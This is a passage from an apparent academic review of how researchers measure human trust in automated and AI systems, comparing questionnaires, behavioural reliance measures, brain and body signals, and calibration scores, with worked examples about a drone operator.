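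McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version of the Jian scale for studies that need frequent ratings. People rate how confident they feel about the assistant, how reliable they find it and how far they can trust it. In October 2023 the researchers recruited two new samples, of 182 and 180 people, and gave about half of the people the full scale and the rest the short one. The short scale's alpha was 0.97 in both samples. On the short scale, an assistant described as having performed badly scored 2.66, and one described as having performed well scored 5.22. The full scale showed a smaller difference, 3.45 against 5.05. Scores on the short scale also changed with the assistant's integrity (whether its recommendations were impartial or skewed towards paying companies), even though none of the three items mentions integrity.

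These results support using the short scale for a quick, one-time measurement of trust. They do not yet show that it can follow changes in trust, because each person read one description and gave one rating. No one answered both versions, so the studies also cannot show how closely a person's scores on the two would agree. McGrath and colleagues chose the items partly for their correlation with people's intention to use the system. This helps the scale predict use but makes it less suited to testing a model in which trust and the intention to rely are separate steps.

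### When one score covers several steps of a model

Kohn and colleagues searched three databases for experiments that measured trust in automation, with a cut-off of June 2020, and added papers that experts recommended. They count 30 measures, but their tables list 29, made up of 16 kinds of self-report, nine behavioural measures and four physiological ones. They assigned each measure to a part of Mayer and colleagues' 1995 trust model, mostly by their own judgment. They placed nearly all the behavioural measures under risk-taking, which is what people do once they trust.

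Kohn and colleagues classified seven of the 16 self-report measures as covering both perceived trustworthiness and trust, five as covering only trust, two as covering only perceived trustworthiness, and two as covering a person's general tendency to trust. The Jian scale is one of the seven that cover both. Its item "The system is reliable" expresses a belief about the machine, whereas "I can trust the system" is closer to a willingness to depend on it.

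A score that combines beliefs about a system with willingness to depend on it cannot test a model that separates the two. Suppose an operator's drone moves from mapping an empty building to flying near civilians. One model predicts that she will think as well of the drone as before but be less willing to depend on it, so her belief ratings will stay at 6 and her willingness ratings will fall from 6 to 2. A rival model predicts that the new setting will make her doubt the drone itself, so both sets of ratings will fall from 6 to 4. If the questionnaire has equally many items of each kind, its average falls from 6 to 4 in both cases.

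A questionnaire may cover both trust and perceived trustworthiness, as long as researchers score them separately. Mayer and Davis's questionnaire for the 1995 model has separate scores for ability, benevolence, integrity and trust. Körber's Trust in Automation scale divides its 19 items into groups, one of which measures trust. Researchers who report only the average of all 19 items lose this separation.

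A scale's label can also describe more than its items measure. *Understanding dimensions of trust in AI through quantitative cognition* (2025) defines "human-like trust" as reliance on an AI's humanlike features, but measures it with statements such as "Smart (AI) technology cares about our well-being," which expresses a belief about benevolence. The four items have loadings of 0.82 to 0.87 on their common factor, so people who agree with one tend to agree with the others, but this doesn't show that the items measure reliance.

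Separate questions were useful for assessing the GPT-3 moral adviser from the previous section, which people rated as trustworthy but had little intention of relying on. According to de Visser and colleagues, people also rated its moral competence highly, but found it lacking because it could not justify its judgments. Averaging these ratings would have wrongly suggested that people thought the adviser was mediocre and were moderately willing to use it.

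The missing justifications may explain the reluctance, but people might also not want moral advice from any machine, however good. An experimenter could give one group an adviser that explains its judgments and see whether they intend to rely on it more. But an intention is still a self-report, and people might consult the adviser more or less often than they expected.

The results of McGrath and colleagues need not contradict this study, because a high correlation between trust and intention to use a system is compatible with a large gap between them. In their first two studies, trust scores strongly predicted intention and, together with the other predictors, explained between 70% and 88% of the variation in it. But if everyone's intention were exactly three points below their trust rating, the correlation would be perfect and hardly anyone would plan to use the machine. McGrath and colleagues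 also compared good systems with bad ones, which would tend to move both ratings together.

### When the same score no longer means the same trust

Even a well-chosen set of items can fail over time if people change how they use the scale. A questionnaire has measurement invariance over time if the same score means the same thing on each occasion. Factor analysis treats the answer to each item as

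answer = intercept + loading × trust + error

The loading is how much the answer changes when trust changes by one unit, and the intercept sets the level of the answer at any given level of trust. Researchers test invariance in three steps, each stricter than the last:

1. *Same factors.* The items group in the same way on each occasion. This fails if new operators answer everything from one general impression but experienced ones distinguish the drone's accuracy from its honesty.
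2. *Same loadings.* A given change in trust moves each answer by the same amount on each occasion. Without this, a two-point rise in March and a two-point rise in June may reflect different changes in trust.
3. *Same intercepts.* People with the same trust give the same answer on each occasion. Only then can researchers compare average scores and conclude that trust has risen or fallen.

In the second step, researchers require the loadings to be equal across sessions, and in the third they require the same of the intercepts. After each step, they check whether the model fits much worse.

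Suppose we could see an operator's trust in a drone on a scale from 0 to 100. At first, she rates the drone's reliability at 1 + 0.06 × trust, so when her trust is 75, she answers 5.5. Then the drone labels an ambulance as a military truck, and her trust falls to 50 and her answer to 4. Over the next month, she hears about other drones that do far worse, and "reliable" comes to mean "reliable for a drone". Her intercept rises from 1 to 2.5, so a trust of 50 now produces the same answer, 5.5, that a trust of 75 did before.

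| | Her trust | Answer by her old standard | Answer she gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 75 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Just after it | 50 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| A month later | 50 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

An operator's questionnaire score may recover completely over a month even though her trust in a drone has not recovered at all. If the drone apologised during that month, a researcher might wrongly credit the apology with repairing her trust.

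If many operators changed their standard for "reliable" but not for "I can trust the drone", the third step would expose the problem, because one item would rise without the other. But if their standards shifted equally on every item, the test would miss the change, because the answers would look exactly as if trust had risen by 25 points. Researchers could catch such a shift by having operators rate the same imaginary drone at each session, such as one that gets seven labels in ten right. If that rating also climbs from 4 to 5.5, the operators' standards have probably changed.

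These tests need many people. Scharowski and colleagues followed a rule of thumb of twenty observations per estimated parameter. A two-factor model of the Jian scale has 25 parameters (12 loadings, 12 error variances and one correlation between the factors), so it calls for 500 people. Intercepts and repeated sessions add more parameters. By contrast, in a 2015 study that Walker and colleagues describe, 15 people drove a car with adaptive cruise control ten times over two months. Their scores on the Jian scale rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth. The drivers' trust may well have grown and then settled, but they were new to the system, so the familiarity item could account for part of the rise. Fifteen people are also too few to test whether their standards changed.

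Shorter scales are easier to repeat but harder to check. With three items, a one-factor model estimates six quantities from six variances and covariances, so it fits almost any data from a single session, and the first step tests very little. Researchers can still compare loadings and intercepts between sessions. With a single question, they cannot carry out any of the three steps, because there is no second item to compare it with to detect a change in the respondent's standard.

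### The cost of asking often

How often researchers need to ask for trust ratings depends on how fast the model predicts trust will change. Under the simple updating rule from the first section, an operator's overtrust shrinks by about 40% with every five photographs she checks, so a researcher might want a rating after every five to track the decline.

If each item takes five seconds, the full Jian scale would interrupt her for a minute after every five photographs, and the three-item scale for 15 seconds. Kohn and colleagues warn that stopping the task to ask questions can change the task and make people perform worse, while waiting until the end makes the ratings depend on memory. They cite a workload study in which a single question did as well as a six-item questionnaire, and repeated use of the questionnaire raised workload by 18%. If trust questions had a similar effect, they could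 also change reliance, because a busier operator may accept more labels without checking.

Fatigue is harder to notice because it can look like stability. An operator tired of the questions may repeat her last answer, and the unchanged ratings would then favour a model in which trust has settled. Scharowski and colleagues included two items that told people which answer to give, so that they could exclude anyone who was not reading the questions. Such items could also help in long sessions, although they add to the questions that tire people.

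Desai's 2012 method for studying robots reduces the burden by having people report only whether their trust has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since their last report, but the answers do not record the size of a change. If an operator's trust rises by 2 points five times and then falls by 30 after a serious error, her reports add up to a net rise of four steps, even though her trust has dropped by 20 points.

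The questions may also change the trust they are meant to measure. The Jian scale opens with the statement that the system is deceptive, and an operator who rates that statement every few minutes might start to look for deception. She would then check more labels, see more of the drone's errors and trust it less, even though the drone's behavior had not changed. Researchers could measure this effect by giving all operators the same drone with the same errors and randomly assigning them to answer after every five photographs, after every fifty or only at the end. If the groups differed in how many labels they checked, the questions would have affected their checking. The four experiments by McGrath and colleagues could not show such an effect because each participant gave a single rating.

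In a team where the drone also adapts, the operator's trust ratings can become part of the process under study. Suppose the drone treats high ratings as a sign of overtrust and responds with more warnings. If the operator finds the warnings tiresome, she may learn to give lower ratings. The warnings would then appear to have reduced her trust, when she had only learned how to stop them. A researcher could guard against this by keeping the ratings from the drone, or by truthfully telling the operator that they will not affect it.

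### Whether there is any alternative to asking

Scharowski and colleagues argue that trust, as an attitude, is subjective, and that studies recording only reliance do not really measure it. The argument is strong when a person's behaviour does not match their attitude. If an overworked operator accepts a label she doubts, a record of her clicks will not show the doubt, but she can report it.

But the argument shows only that researchers need to ask people about their trust, not that the answers are accurate. Kohn and colleagues note that people find it difficult to estimate their own trust precisely. The argument also depends on how trust is defined. If trust is an interaction policy, as de Visser and colleagues proposed in 2023, then when an operator always opens photographs taken in fog, researchers can observe part of her policy without asking her.

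Besides rating scales, Scharowski and colleagues list interviews, open-ended questions and thinking aloud as ways to study a subjective attitude. Asking the operator whose score returned to 5.5 what she now means by "reliable" might reveal her changed standard more easily than any factor analysis. Such conversations take too long to repeat after every five photographs, but a researcher could hold one whenever the scores changed unexpectedly.

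Kohn and colleagues recommend combining behavioural measures with self-reports, because each can help to explain the other. If the operator's trust rating has returned to 5.5 but she still opens far more photographs than she did before the failure, her trust may not have recovered, although she could also be opening more because a quiet week has given her time.

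## Behaviour and bodily signals as measures of trust

Researchers can record what an operator does with a drone's labels all day without asking her questions, and sensors on her head and skin can collect data without interrupting her work. But factors other than trust also affect both kinds of record, as they do questionnaire answers.

### What each behavioural measure needs from the task

The simplest measure is the share of the drone's labels that the operator accepts. It works only if she is free to refuse them, and it overstates her reliance whenever she would have chosen the same label herself. If she ignores the drone, labels 100 photographs on her own and agrees with it on 75, her acceptance rate is 75%.

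Counting switches avoids this problem. The operator first gives her own label, then sees the drone's, and the researcher counts how often she changes her answer to match it. Only the 25 disagreements are informative, so the task needs many photographs. She also has to commit to an answer before she sees the drone's, which she might never do at work.

When the answer is a number, researchers can measure how far she moves towards the drone's. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, used a standard formula:

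weight of advice = (second answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the operator counts 20 vehicles, the drone reports 40 and she settles on 25, the weight is 5/20, or 0.25. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The formula becomes erratic when the two answers are close. If she counts 20, the drone reports 21 and she enters 22 by mistake, the weight is 2.

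Love and colleagues asked 89 people to judge the balance of orange and blue in a display by moving a slider, and gave them advice that a program drew at random from around the right answer. About 26% of the resulting advice weights fell below 0 or above 1, probably because people cannot place a mouse exactly. Researchers often replace such values with 0 or 1, which in this experiment created false peaks at 0 and 1. The average weight can also mislead, since someone who always moves 30% of the way towards the advice has the same average as someone who adopts it fully three times in ten and otherwise ignores it. Love and colleagues suggest plotting each person's shifts against the distance of the advice and using the slope of the line instead.

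Delegation is easiest to measure when control can pass between person and agent at any moment. In *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021), 30 people defended cities from falling missiles with the help of simulated agents that aimed the gun. Participants could take over the aiming whenever they liked. They took over for about 1 second per 90-second round with a perfect agent, and for 24 to 28 seconds with agents that hit about 30% of the missiles on their own.

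Checking is informative about trust only if it is optional and takes time or effort. If opening photographs takes no effort, an operator may open them all out of curiosity. Response time requires precise records and can be measured only for people who respond. Eloy, Doherty and colleagues (2022), in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust*, timed how long people took to move a map pin that a scripted agent had placed. Participants who never moved a pin, who may have been the most trusting, had no response time. Researchers also interpret slow responses differently. Eloy and colleagues treated them as a sign of mental demand, while Walliser, de Visser and Shaw treated the time people spent reviewing a drone's photograph as a sign of scrutiny.

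### Four operators with the same acceptance rate

A small invented example shows how far acceptance can drift from trust. Suppose 80 of the day's 100 photographs show open country and 20 show roads near a hospital, where a wrong label costs 100 minutes of extra work. An operator opens a photograph if she expects to save more time than the check takes. She works out the saving from what she believes about her own accuracy and the drone's:

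expected saving = (her accuracy − the drone's accuracy) × cost of a wrong label

| Operator | Believes the drone is right | Believes she is right | Time per check | Cost of a wrong country label | Saving, country | Saving, hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 90% | 100% | 2 min | 10 min | 1 min | 10 min |
| Busy | 70% | 100% | 5 min | 10 min | 3 min | 30 min |
| Unsure of her eyes | 70% | 75% | 2 min | 10 min | 0.5 min | 5 min |
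| Low stakes | 70% | 100% | 2 min | 5 min | 1.5 min | 30 min |

All four operators accept the 80 country labels and check the other 20, so each has an acceptance rate of 80%, but only the first thinks the drone is right 90% of the time. If the busy operator cleared her backlog and a check again took 2 minutes, she would check every photograph. Her acceptance rate would fall from 80% to 0% with no change in her beliefs about the drone.

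Self-confidence causes a similar difficulty in the experiment by Love and colleagues, who made the advice less accurate for part of the session and then restored its accuracy. The average weight of advice fell from 0.57 to 0.32 and recovered only to 0.46, which looks as if people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. But participants also had some reason to rely on themselves more, because practice had reduced the average error of their first answers from 3.06 to 2.75 percentage points.

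Love and colleagues reply that this can't be the whole explanation, because people's final answers were less accurate than at the start (an average error of 1.79 points against 1.58). That shows people gave the advice too little weight, but not why. They may have doubted the advice or overrated their own improvement. Asking them how accurate they thought they and the adviser were would have helped to separate these explanations.

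### How closely ratings and reliance agree

Daronnat and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.80 between trust ratings and the time people spent overriding the agent (−1 would mean that higher ratings always went with less overriding). But ratings correlated almost as strongly with workload, at −0.73. A bad agent gives people more to do, so it can simultaneously lower their trust, tire them and force them to take over.

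The correlation also pools agents that ranged from perfect to very poor, which can hide the relationship for any single agent. Suppose three operators each work with a good drone and a bad one.

| | Trust ratings | Labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good drone | 5, 6, 7 | 90%, 85%, 80% |
| Bad drone | 1, 2, 3 | 40%, 35%, 30% |

The correlation between trust and acceptance is 0.85 across all six pairs of values, but −1 for each drone separately, because the operator who trusts the drone most accepts the fewest of its labels. The pooled correlation shows only that the operators can tell a good drone from a bad one. Validating a model of how trust develops requires evidence that when an operator's trust in a particular drone changes, her reliance on it changes too.

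Daronnat and colleagues also report that several measures together predict trust ratings with an adjusted R² of 0.915, where 1 would be a perfect fit. This figure is doubtful because, in the same analysis, age alone has an R² of 0.686, although its correlation with trust was only 0.08. Such results can arise when researchers fit a regression without an intercept, because each predictor's R² then also reflects the average level of trust.

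Eloy and colleagues found a weaker link. In their experiment, 38 students worked in pairs with a scripted agent to place crime-prevention resources on a map of Denver. When the agent was less reliable, trust ratings fell by 0.31 points (*p* < 0.001). The number of the agent's 12 pins that each person left in place fell by 0.32, but this was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.12). Eloy and colleagues conclude that the change in reliability affected people's feelings more than their actions. However, the estimated drop in pins had a standard error of 0.20, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no change to a drop of about 0.7 pins. In addition, either partner could move a pin, so one person's count depended partly on the other's decisions.

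Other studies disagree on whether people's trust ratings match their behaviour. Love and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues in which the two agreed closely, and work by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. They also cite Schmitt and colleagues, whose participants answered comprehension questions with a chatbot's help. Those participants' ratings and behaviour differed so much that the researchers called it a "trust reliance paradox". Some of this disagreement probably arises because the machines differed more from one another in some experiments than in others.

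### Distrust that spreads from one drone to the others

The four-drone experiment by Walliser, de Visser and Shaw (2023) allows a closer comparison, because the same people rated each drone and chose which of its labels to check. Its four groups, of about 40 people each, differed in whether one drone was faulty and whether people received information about the drones' accuracy. The table gives eta-squared values, which measure effect size on a scale from 0 to 1.

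| Comparison | Checking | Trust ratings after the task |
|---|---|---|
| Four perfect drones, informed against uninformed people | Informed people checked much less (0.34) | Informed people trusted the drones much more (0.45) |
| One faulty drone, informed people | They checked the faulty drone more than the others | They trusted the faulty drone much less (0.44) |
| One faulty drone against none, uninformed people | No significant difference | No significant difference |

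Trust ratings and checking changed together here, even though the drones performed equally well for informed and uninformed people. Workload is therefore unlikely to explain why uninformed people trusted perfect drones less, unless their extra checking tired them enough to affect their ratings.

The informed people with one faulty drone also gave their three sound drones lower trust ratings than the informed people whose drones were all perfect gave theirs. They checked the sound drones more often and spent longer on each check. de Visser and colleagues call this a system-wide trust effect, in which one faulty machine lowers people's opinion of similar machines that work well. Habit could explain the extra checks, since someone who keeps opening one drone's photographs may start opening them all, but habit alone would not lower the ratings. Because the two measures have different weaknesses,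 their agreement is better evidence of distrust than either alone.

The statistical support for the spread is weaker than the effect sizes suggest. Walliser and colleagues report it as an interaction between drone and reliability condition, with an eta-squared of 0.17 for checking and 0.42 for trust. That interaction includes the faulty drone, so a large difference for that drone alone could produce it. A direct test would compare only the sound drones between the two groups.

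If the effect holds, a model in which trust in each drone depends only on that drone's own record will fail, because it would predict that news of one faulty drone leaves trust in the other three unchanged. An operator who learns that one of four similar drones has a fault might reasonably doubt an assurance that the rest are perfect. But people whose drones really are perfect then undertrust them and check them needlessly. De Visser and colleagues report that people who received both accuracy information and training came closest to the best checking rates and response times.

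### What brain and body signals have shown

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp many times a second. Stites, Matzen and colleagues (2026), in *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation*, used it to study the brain's response to single errors. Bales, Hayman and colleagues (2025), in *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming*, used it to see whether activity in distant parts of the brain rises and falls together as trust changes. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which Eloy and colleagues used, tracks changes in blood oxygen by shining infrared light into the head. Rindfuss, Leary and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures*, combined EEG and fNIRS with measures of heart activity, breathing, skin conductance and eye movements.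 The machines in all four studies were simulated or scripted.

| Study | People | Machine | What the signal had to match | Test on new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloy and colleagues | 38 students in 19 pairs | Agent placing pins on a map | Whether people moved the agent's pin | None |
| Bales and colleagues | 10 students | Robot arm placing cubes, 90% or 30% accurate | Each person's own trust slider | None |
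| Rindfuss and colleagues | 12 adults | System looking for troops in satellite data, 84% or 67% accurate | Trust slider every 45 seconds | Predictions got worse |
| Stites and colleagues | 24 laboratory employees | Algorithm identifying letters, 90% or 60% accurate | The machine's errors, and trust ratings after each block | None |

The 2026 study followed up a 2018 experiment by de Visser and colleagues, in which people alternated between doing a quick arrow-sorting task and watching a simulated algorithm do it with 60% or 90% accuracy. When people make a mistake in such a task, a negative voltage appears within about a tenth of a second, followed by a positive one. The 2018 team found both responses when people only watched the algorithm make a mistake. The negative response was the same size at both levels of accuracy, but the positive response was larger when the 90% algorithm made the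 mistake and in people who gave the algorithm higher trust ratings. The team interpreted this to mean that a mistake attracts more attention when people trust the machine that makes it.

Stites and colleagues replaced the arrows with letters and reproduced only part of this. They found no early negative response to the algorithm's errors. The positive response appeared, but it was no larger for the more accurate algorithm and did not correlate with trust. Instead, a later positive response, about half a second after the algorithm's answer, was larger for errors by the 90% algorithm. Of the 12 correlations between brain responses and trust ratings, one was significant, at −0.49. It was for the later response, which was smaller when trust was higher, the opposite of the 2018 result. The reported *p*-value of 0.032 doesn't account for all 12 tests. Correcting the published test statistic for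 all of them gives a *p*-value of about 0.19, so the correlation could easily be due to chance.

Stites and colleagues point out that the later response resembles a well-known brain response to rare events of any kind. The 90% algorithm erred in one answer in ten and the 60% algorithm in four, so an error by the better algorithm was more surprising whether or not anyone trusted it. Participants also only watched, without having to decide whether to rely on an answer or risking anything if it was wrong. The experiment therefore involved little trust, if trust means a willingness to be vulnerable.

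In the fNIRS study, which did involve decisions, Eloy and colleagues compared the 15 seconds before a person rejected the agent's pin by moving it with similar periods before a person accepted it by leaving it in place. A region near the front of the brain that is associated with judging other people was more active before a rejection, but only when the agent was reliable or explained itself. When the agent was unreliable, a different region was less active before a rejection. Four regions, two blood-oxygen measures and four conditions allow 32 comparisons, of which one or two would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. Accepting a pin also required no action, so the activity before a rejection might come from planning where to move the pin.

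Eloy and colleagues compared average activity and did not test any predictions, though they write that their results make it feasible to predict whether someone will trust the agent. Bales and colleagues did test predictions. Their participants moved a slider whenever their trust in the robot arm changed, and each participant's data were modelled separately. They set aside a random tenth of the data points, fitted the model to the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times. Measures of how brain regions work together usually predicted the slider position better than the strength of the signals in each region. With one set of electrodes, these measures were better for all ten participants, although for some the gain was tiny.

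These tests were fairly easy to pass. Test points picked at random often fall just before or after points used to fit the model, when brain activity and trust may have been nearly the same. Holding back a whole later part of the session would be a harder test. Each model also used 30 predictors, and one participant moved the slider only 66 times, which left about 59 reports for fitting.

Rindfuss and colleagues held back a whole trial from each person's session, six minutes of work with eight ratings. Their models accounted for 64% of the variation in the unseen ratings, and a typical prediction was off by about 13% of the scale. That is impressive for ratings given every 45 seconds, but some participants gave high ratings throughout and others low ones, so a model can do well just by learning each person's usual rating. Suppose one operator's ratings stay within a few points of 90 out of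 100 and another's within a few points of 20. A model that always predicted 90 for the first and 20 for the second would account for about 98% of the variation without tracking any changes in trust.

The models could learn such differences without the sensors, because their candidate predictors also included session number, personality scores, age, race and a slider on which participants reported, after each trial, how much they had relied on the system. Rindfuss and colleagues show that the predictions often rose and fell with the ratings during a session, which a constant prediction could not do, though they were less accurate for people whose trust changed sharply. Researchers could find out how much the sensors contribute by comparing the full model with one that uses only each person's average rating for that day.

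### When a signal learns from ratings

A model trained to predict ratings tends to reproduce their systematic errors. In the earlier example, the operator came to read "reliable" as "reliable for a drone", so her rating returned to 5.5 while her trust stayed at 50 out of 100. If a sensor detected her actual trust, it would imply a rating of 4, and the researcher would record an error of 1.5 points. The researcher would record no error for a sensor that followed her changed use of the word. Random errors in the ratings largely cancel out when a model has enough data, but a shift in standards that many people share does not.

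A signal trained only on ratings cannot be shown to measure trust better than the ratings do. It can still be useful, because it might estimate what the operator would have answered at moments when nobody wants to interrupt her. The 64% reported by Rindfuss and colleagues supports the claim that sensors can replace the slider for people whose data the model was trained on, but not the claim that sensors measure trust independently of the ratings.

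A signal trained to predict behaviour, such as which labels the operator accepts, may track how busy she is instead of how much she trusts the machine, because busy operators accept more labels. Rindfuss and colleagues acknowledge that measures of how people divide their attention cannot be separated from workload. Signals that respond to a machine's errors have a similar weakness, since an error can cause surprise, extra work and a loss of trust within the same few seconds.

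Misreading a bodily signal matters more when the machine also adapts. Eloy and colleagues imagine an agent that places a pin, detects increased activity in its teammates' brains, infers that they distrust it and reconsiders how it explains itself. If the activity actually came from planning where to move the pin, the agent would be adapting to planning rather than distrust. A researcher watching the agent and its teammates respond to each other might still conclude that they were calibrating their trust.

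### What agreement would have to look like

Two measures can agree because both reflect trust, or because a poorly performing drone affects trust, workload and surprise at the same time. To test a claim that a brain signal rises as trust falls, for example, researchers need to change the task in ways that should affect trust differently from workload and surprise.

| Change | If the signal reflects distrust | If it reflects workload | If it reflects surprise |
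|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many photographs per hour from the same drone | Little change | Rises | Little change |
| A rare right label from a drone that is usually wrong | Falls slightly | Little change | Jumps |
| A believable warning that the drone has become less accurate, before its next label | Rises and stays up | Little change | Jumps, then settles |

Parts of such a test already exist. In the missile game, missiles appeared four times as often in the hardest rounds as in the easiest, but trust ratings hardly varied with difficulty (a correlation of −0.08). A measure of trust should remain stable when the work gets harder and the agent stays the same, so this result gives some reassurance that the ratings were not simply another measure of workload, despite their close link with it.

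Stites and colleagues tested something like the warning by telling half of their participants which letter the algorithm identified better. This affected neither brain responses nor trust ratings, whereas information changed both ratings and checking in the four-drone experiment. One likely reason is that Stites's participants saw the right letter and the algorithm's answer every time, so they could soon judge its accuracy themselves. They also rated their trust only after watching 160 answers. The drone supervisors saw a photograph only if they chose to open it. A fair test would measure trust and the signal straight after the warning, before participants could judge accuracy from experience.

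The measures should also agree within each person over time. If an operator's trust rating of a drone falls after an error, the bodily signal should change in the same period, and she should start checking the drone more often unless a backlog or low stakes discourage it. Researchers should state those exceptions in advance. Otherwise, they could explain away every disagreement as an effect of workload.

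Finally, the signal has to work for people whose data were not used to build the model. Eloy and colleagues cite an earlier fNIRS study by Hirshfield and colleagues, in which a classifier detected suspicion with an average accuracy of 76% in people it had not been trained on. However, those people were suspicious of information from another person, not from a machine. For the drone, researchers could train a model on one group of operators, test it on another, and compare its predictions with those based on a simple count of the drone's recent errors. If the count predicted the new operators' trust just as well, the sensor data would not have improved the predictions.

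## Measuring trustworthiness and comparing it with trust

An operator who expects her drone to label 80 out of 100 photographs correctly may be overtrusting it, undertrusting it or exactly right. Her questionnaire answers, clicks and brain signals cannot show which, because they are all data about her. To find out whether her trust is calibrated, a researcher has to also measure the drone's accuracy and express both measurements on the same scale.

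### Subtracting one number from the other

Miscalibration at time *t* is a difference:

miscalibration(*t*) = perceived trustworthiness(*t*) − actual trustworthiness(*t*)

Subtracting trustworthiness from trust gives a positive value for overtrust and a negative value for undertrust. The subtraction makes sense only if both terms have the same unit. Suppose an operator rates their trust in a drone as 5 out of 7, and the drone is right 90% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, while treating the lowest point of the scale as zero gives 67%. Neither conversion is justified, because nobody knows which rating a person who expects 90% accuracy would choose. Tielman and colleagues consider it an open question whether it makes sense to compare questionnaire scores with a trustworthiness number.

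A researcher can avoid the conversion by asking the operator how many of the drone's next 100 labels she expects to be right. If she answers 80 and the drone gets 90 right, she undertrusts it by 10 points. But this works only for ability. Her answer doesn't show whether she thinks the drone reports its uncertainty truthfully, or how willing she is to depend on it.

Trust and trustworthiness also have to refer to the same tasks. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked 200 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a real classifier that was 86% accurate. To include enough mistakes, they picked reviews on which the classifier was right only half the time. A participant who correctly believed the classifier was 86% accurate overall would have overestimated its accuracy in the session by 36 percentage points.

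Unless an experimenter has programmed the drone's accuracy, the second term is an estimate too. If the drone gets 18 out of 20 labels right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 97%. After 90 right out of 100, the range is still about 83% to 94%, so a gap of 5 points may be only sampling error. Programming the accuracy removes this uncertainty, but the drone's record can still differ from the programmed rate. A drone set to 90% may get only 16 of its first 20 labels right, and an operator who then expects 80% has learned sensibly from what she saw. Researchers should report how far her expectation is from both the drone's record and the programmed rate.

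Walker and colleagues argue that assessing the balance between trust and capability reveals more about how and why people use automation than measuring it objectively. One of their examples of good calibration is a driver who gets ready to take over when she expects the car to ask her to. However, an observer must find out whether the car does ask before calling her well calibrated, and doing so is a rough measurement of the car.

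### Why an average gap of zero can hide large errors

A drone might be right about 90% of the photographs it takes in clear weather and 50% of those it takes in fog, with equal numbers of each. An operator who always expects it to be right 70% of the time undertrusts it by 20 points in clear weather and overtrusts it by 20 points in fog. These errors cancel, so her average error is zero even though her trust is miscalibrated in both conditions.

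Lee and See define resolution as how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Resolution is poor when trust changes little across a wide range of capability. The operator's resolution is poor here because her trust stays the same while the drone's accuracy varies by 40 points. The table compares her with two other operators. All three judge 70% of photographs correctly when they work alone, know their own accuracy, and follow either their own judgment or the drone's, depending on which they expect to be better.

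| Operator | Expects in clear weather | Expects in fog | Average gap | Average size of gap | Final labels right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 70% | 70% | 0 | 20 | 70% |
| Slightly responsive | 75% | 65% | 0 | 15 | 80% |
| Pessimistic | 80% | 40% | −10 | 10 | 80% |

The pessimistic operator has the worst average gap, but she follows the drone in clear weather and her own judgment in fog, which is the best choice anyone could make from the weather alone. The steady operator considers the drone exactly as good as herself, so she has no reason to prefer either, and she is right 70% of the time whichever she follows. A researcher who reported only the average gap would rank the steady operator above the pessimistic one.

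The slightly responsive operator does as well as the pessimist, although her trust varies by only 10 points. Tielman and colleagues ask whether better calibration is always worth the effort. It might not be for her, since knowing the drone's exact accuracy in each kind of weather would not change any of her decisions. That knowledge would matter if she had to choose between this drone and another.

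Lee and See add two kinds of specificity. When functional specificity is high, an operator trusts particular functions rather than the machine as a whole, and might trust the drone to navigate but not to label. When temporal specificity is high, trust follows the machine's capability from moment to moment, including changes caused by the situation, such as fog. To measure either, researchers have to ask about each function and each condition separately, and then score the drone in the same categories. If they ask only about "the drone", they cannot tell whether the operator's trust varies by function or condition.

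How finely to divide the conditions is a matter of judgement. Cancro, Pan and Foulds (2022), in *Tell Me Something That Will Help Me Trust You*, define trust calibration as deciding case by case whether to trust a recommendation. They point out that knowing an agent was 99% accurate in testing does not help a person tell whether the present case is among the 1% it gets wrong. But subtracting actual from expected accuracy does not work for single cases, because each label is either right or wrong. An operator who correctly expects 90% accuracy in clear weather would be off by 10 points on nine labels and by 90 on the tenth. For single cases, researchers usually score her decision whether to trust the label instead of her expectation.

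### Scoring what people do with right and wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues score decisions with the same two-step procedure as studies that count switches, in which people answer before and after seeing the advice. Here too only disagreements are informative, which leaves four cases for the drone:

| Her first label | Drone's label | Her final label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on AI |
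| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |

They calculate two ratios from these:

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on AI / (correct reliance on AI + underreliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + overreliance)

An older method, which Raees and Papangelis found in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed, ignores the operator's first answer. It counts a wrong final label as overreliance whenever the drone was also wrong, even if the operator had chosen that label before seeing the drone's.

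Neither ratio means much without the other. In the hotel experiment, participants who received no explanations had a relative self-reliance of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But someone who rejected 72% of all contrary advice at random would be expected to get the same score, with a relative AI reliance of 28%, close to the participants' 30%. If people accept contrary advice at random, their two ratios add up to 100% on average, and these participants' ratios added up to 101%.

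A second group also saw which words had influenced the classifier. Their relative AI reliance was 39% and their relative self-reliance 69%, a total of 108%. The highlighted words may have helped them tell good advice from bad, but each ratio has a standard error of about 3 points, so the improvement is uncertain. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but their effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ detectably between right and wrong advice. These gains should also be read with caution, because people can improve their score just by following advice more when most of it is right.

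Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together outperform each of them alone. This is too strict in some cases. Suppose the drone labels 90 photographs correctly, including all 70 that the operator gets right. Her best policy is to accept every label, which gives her 90. That only equals the drone's score, so her reliance would be inappropriate by this definition.

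### Separating how much from when

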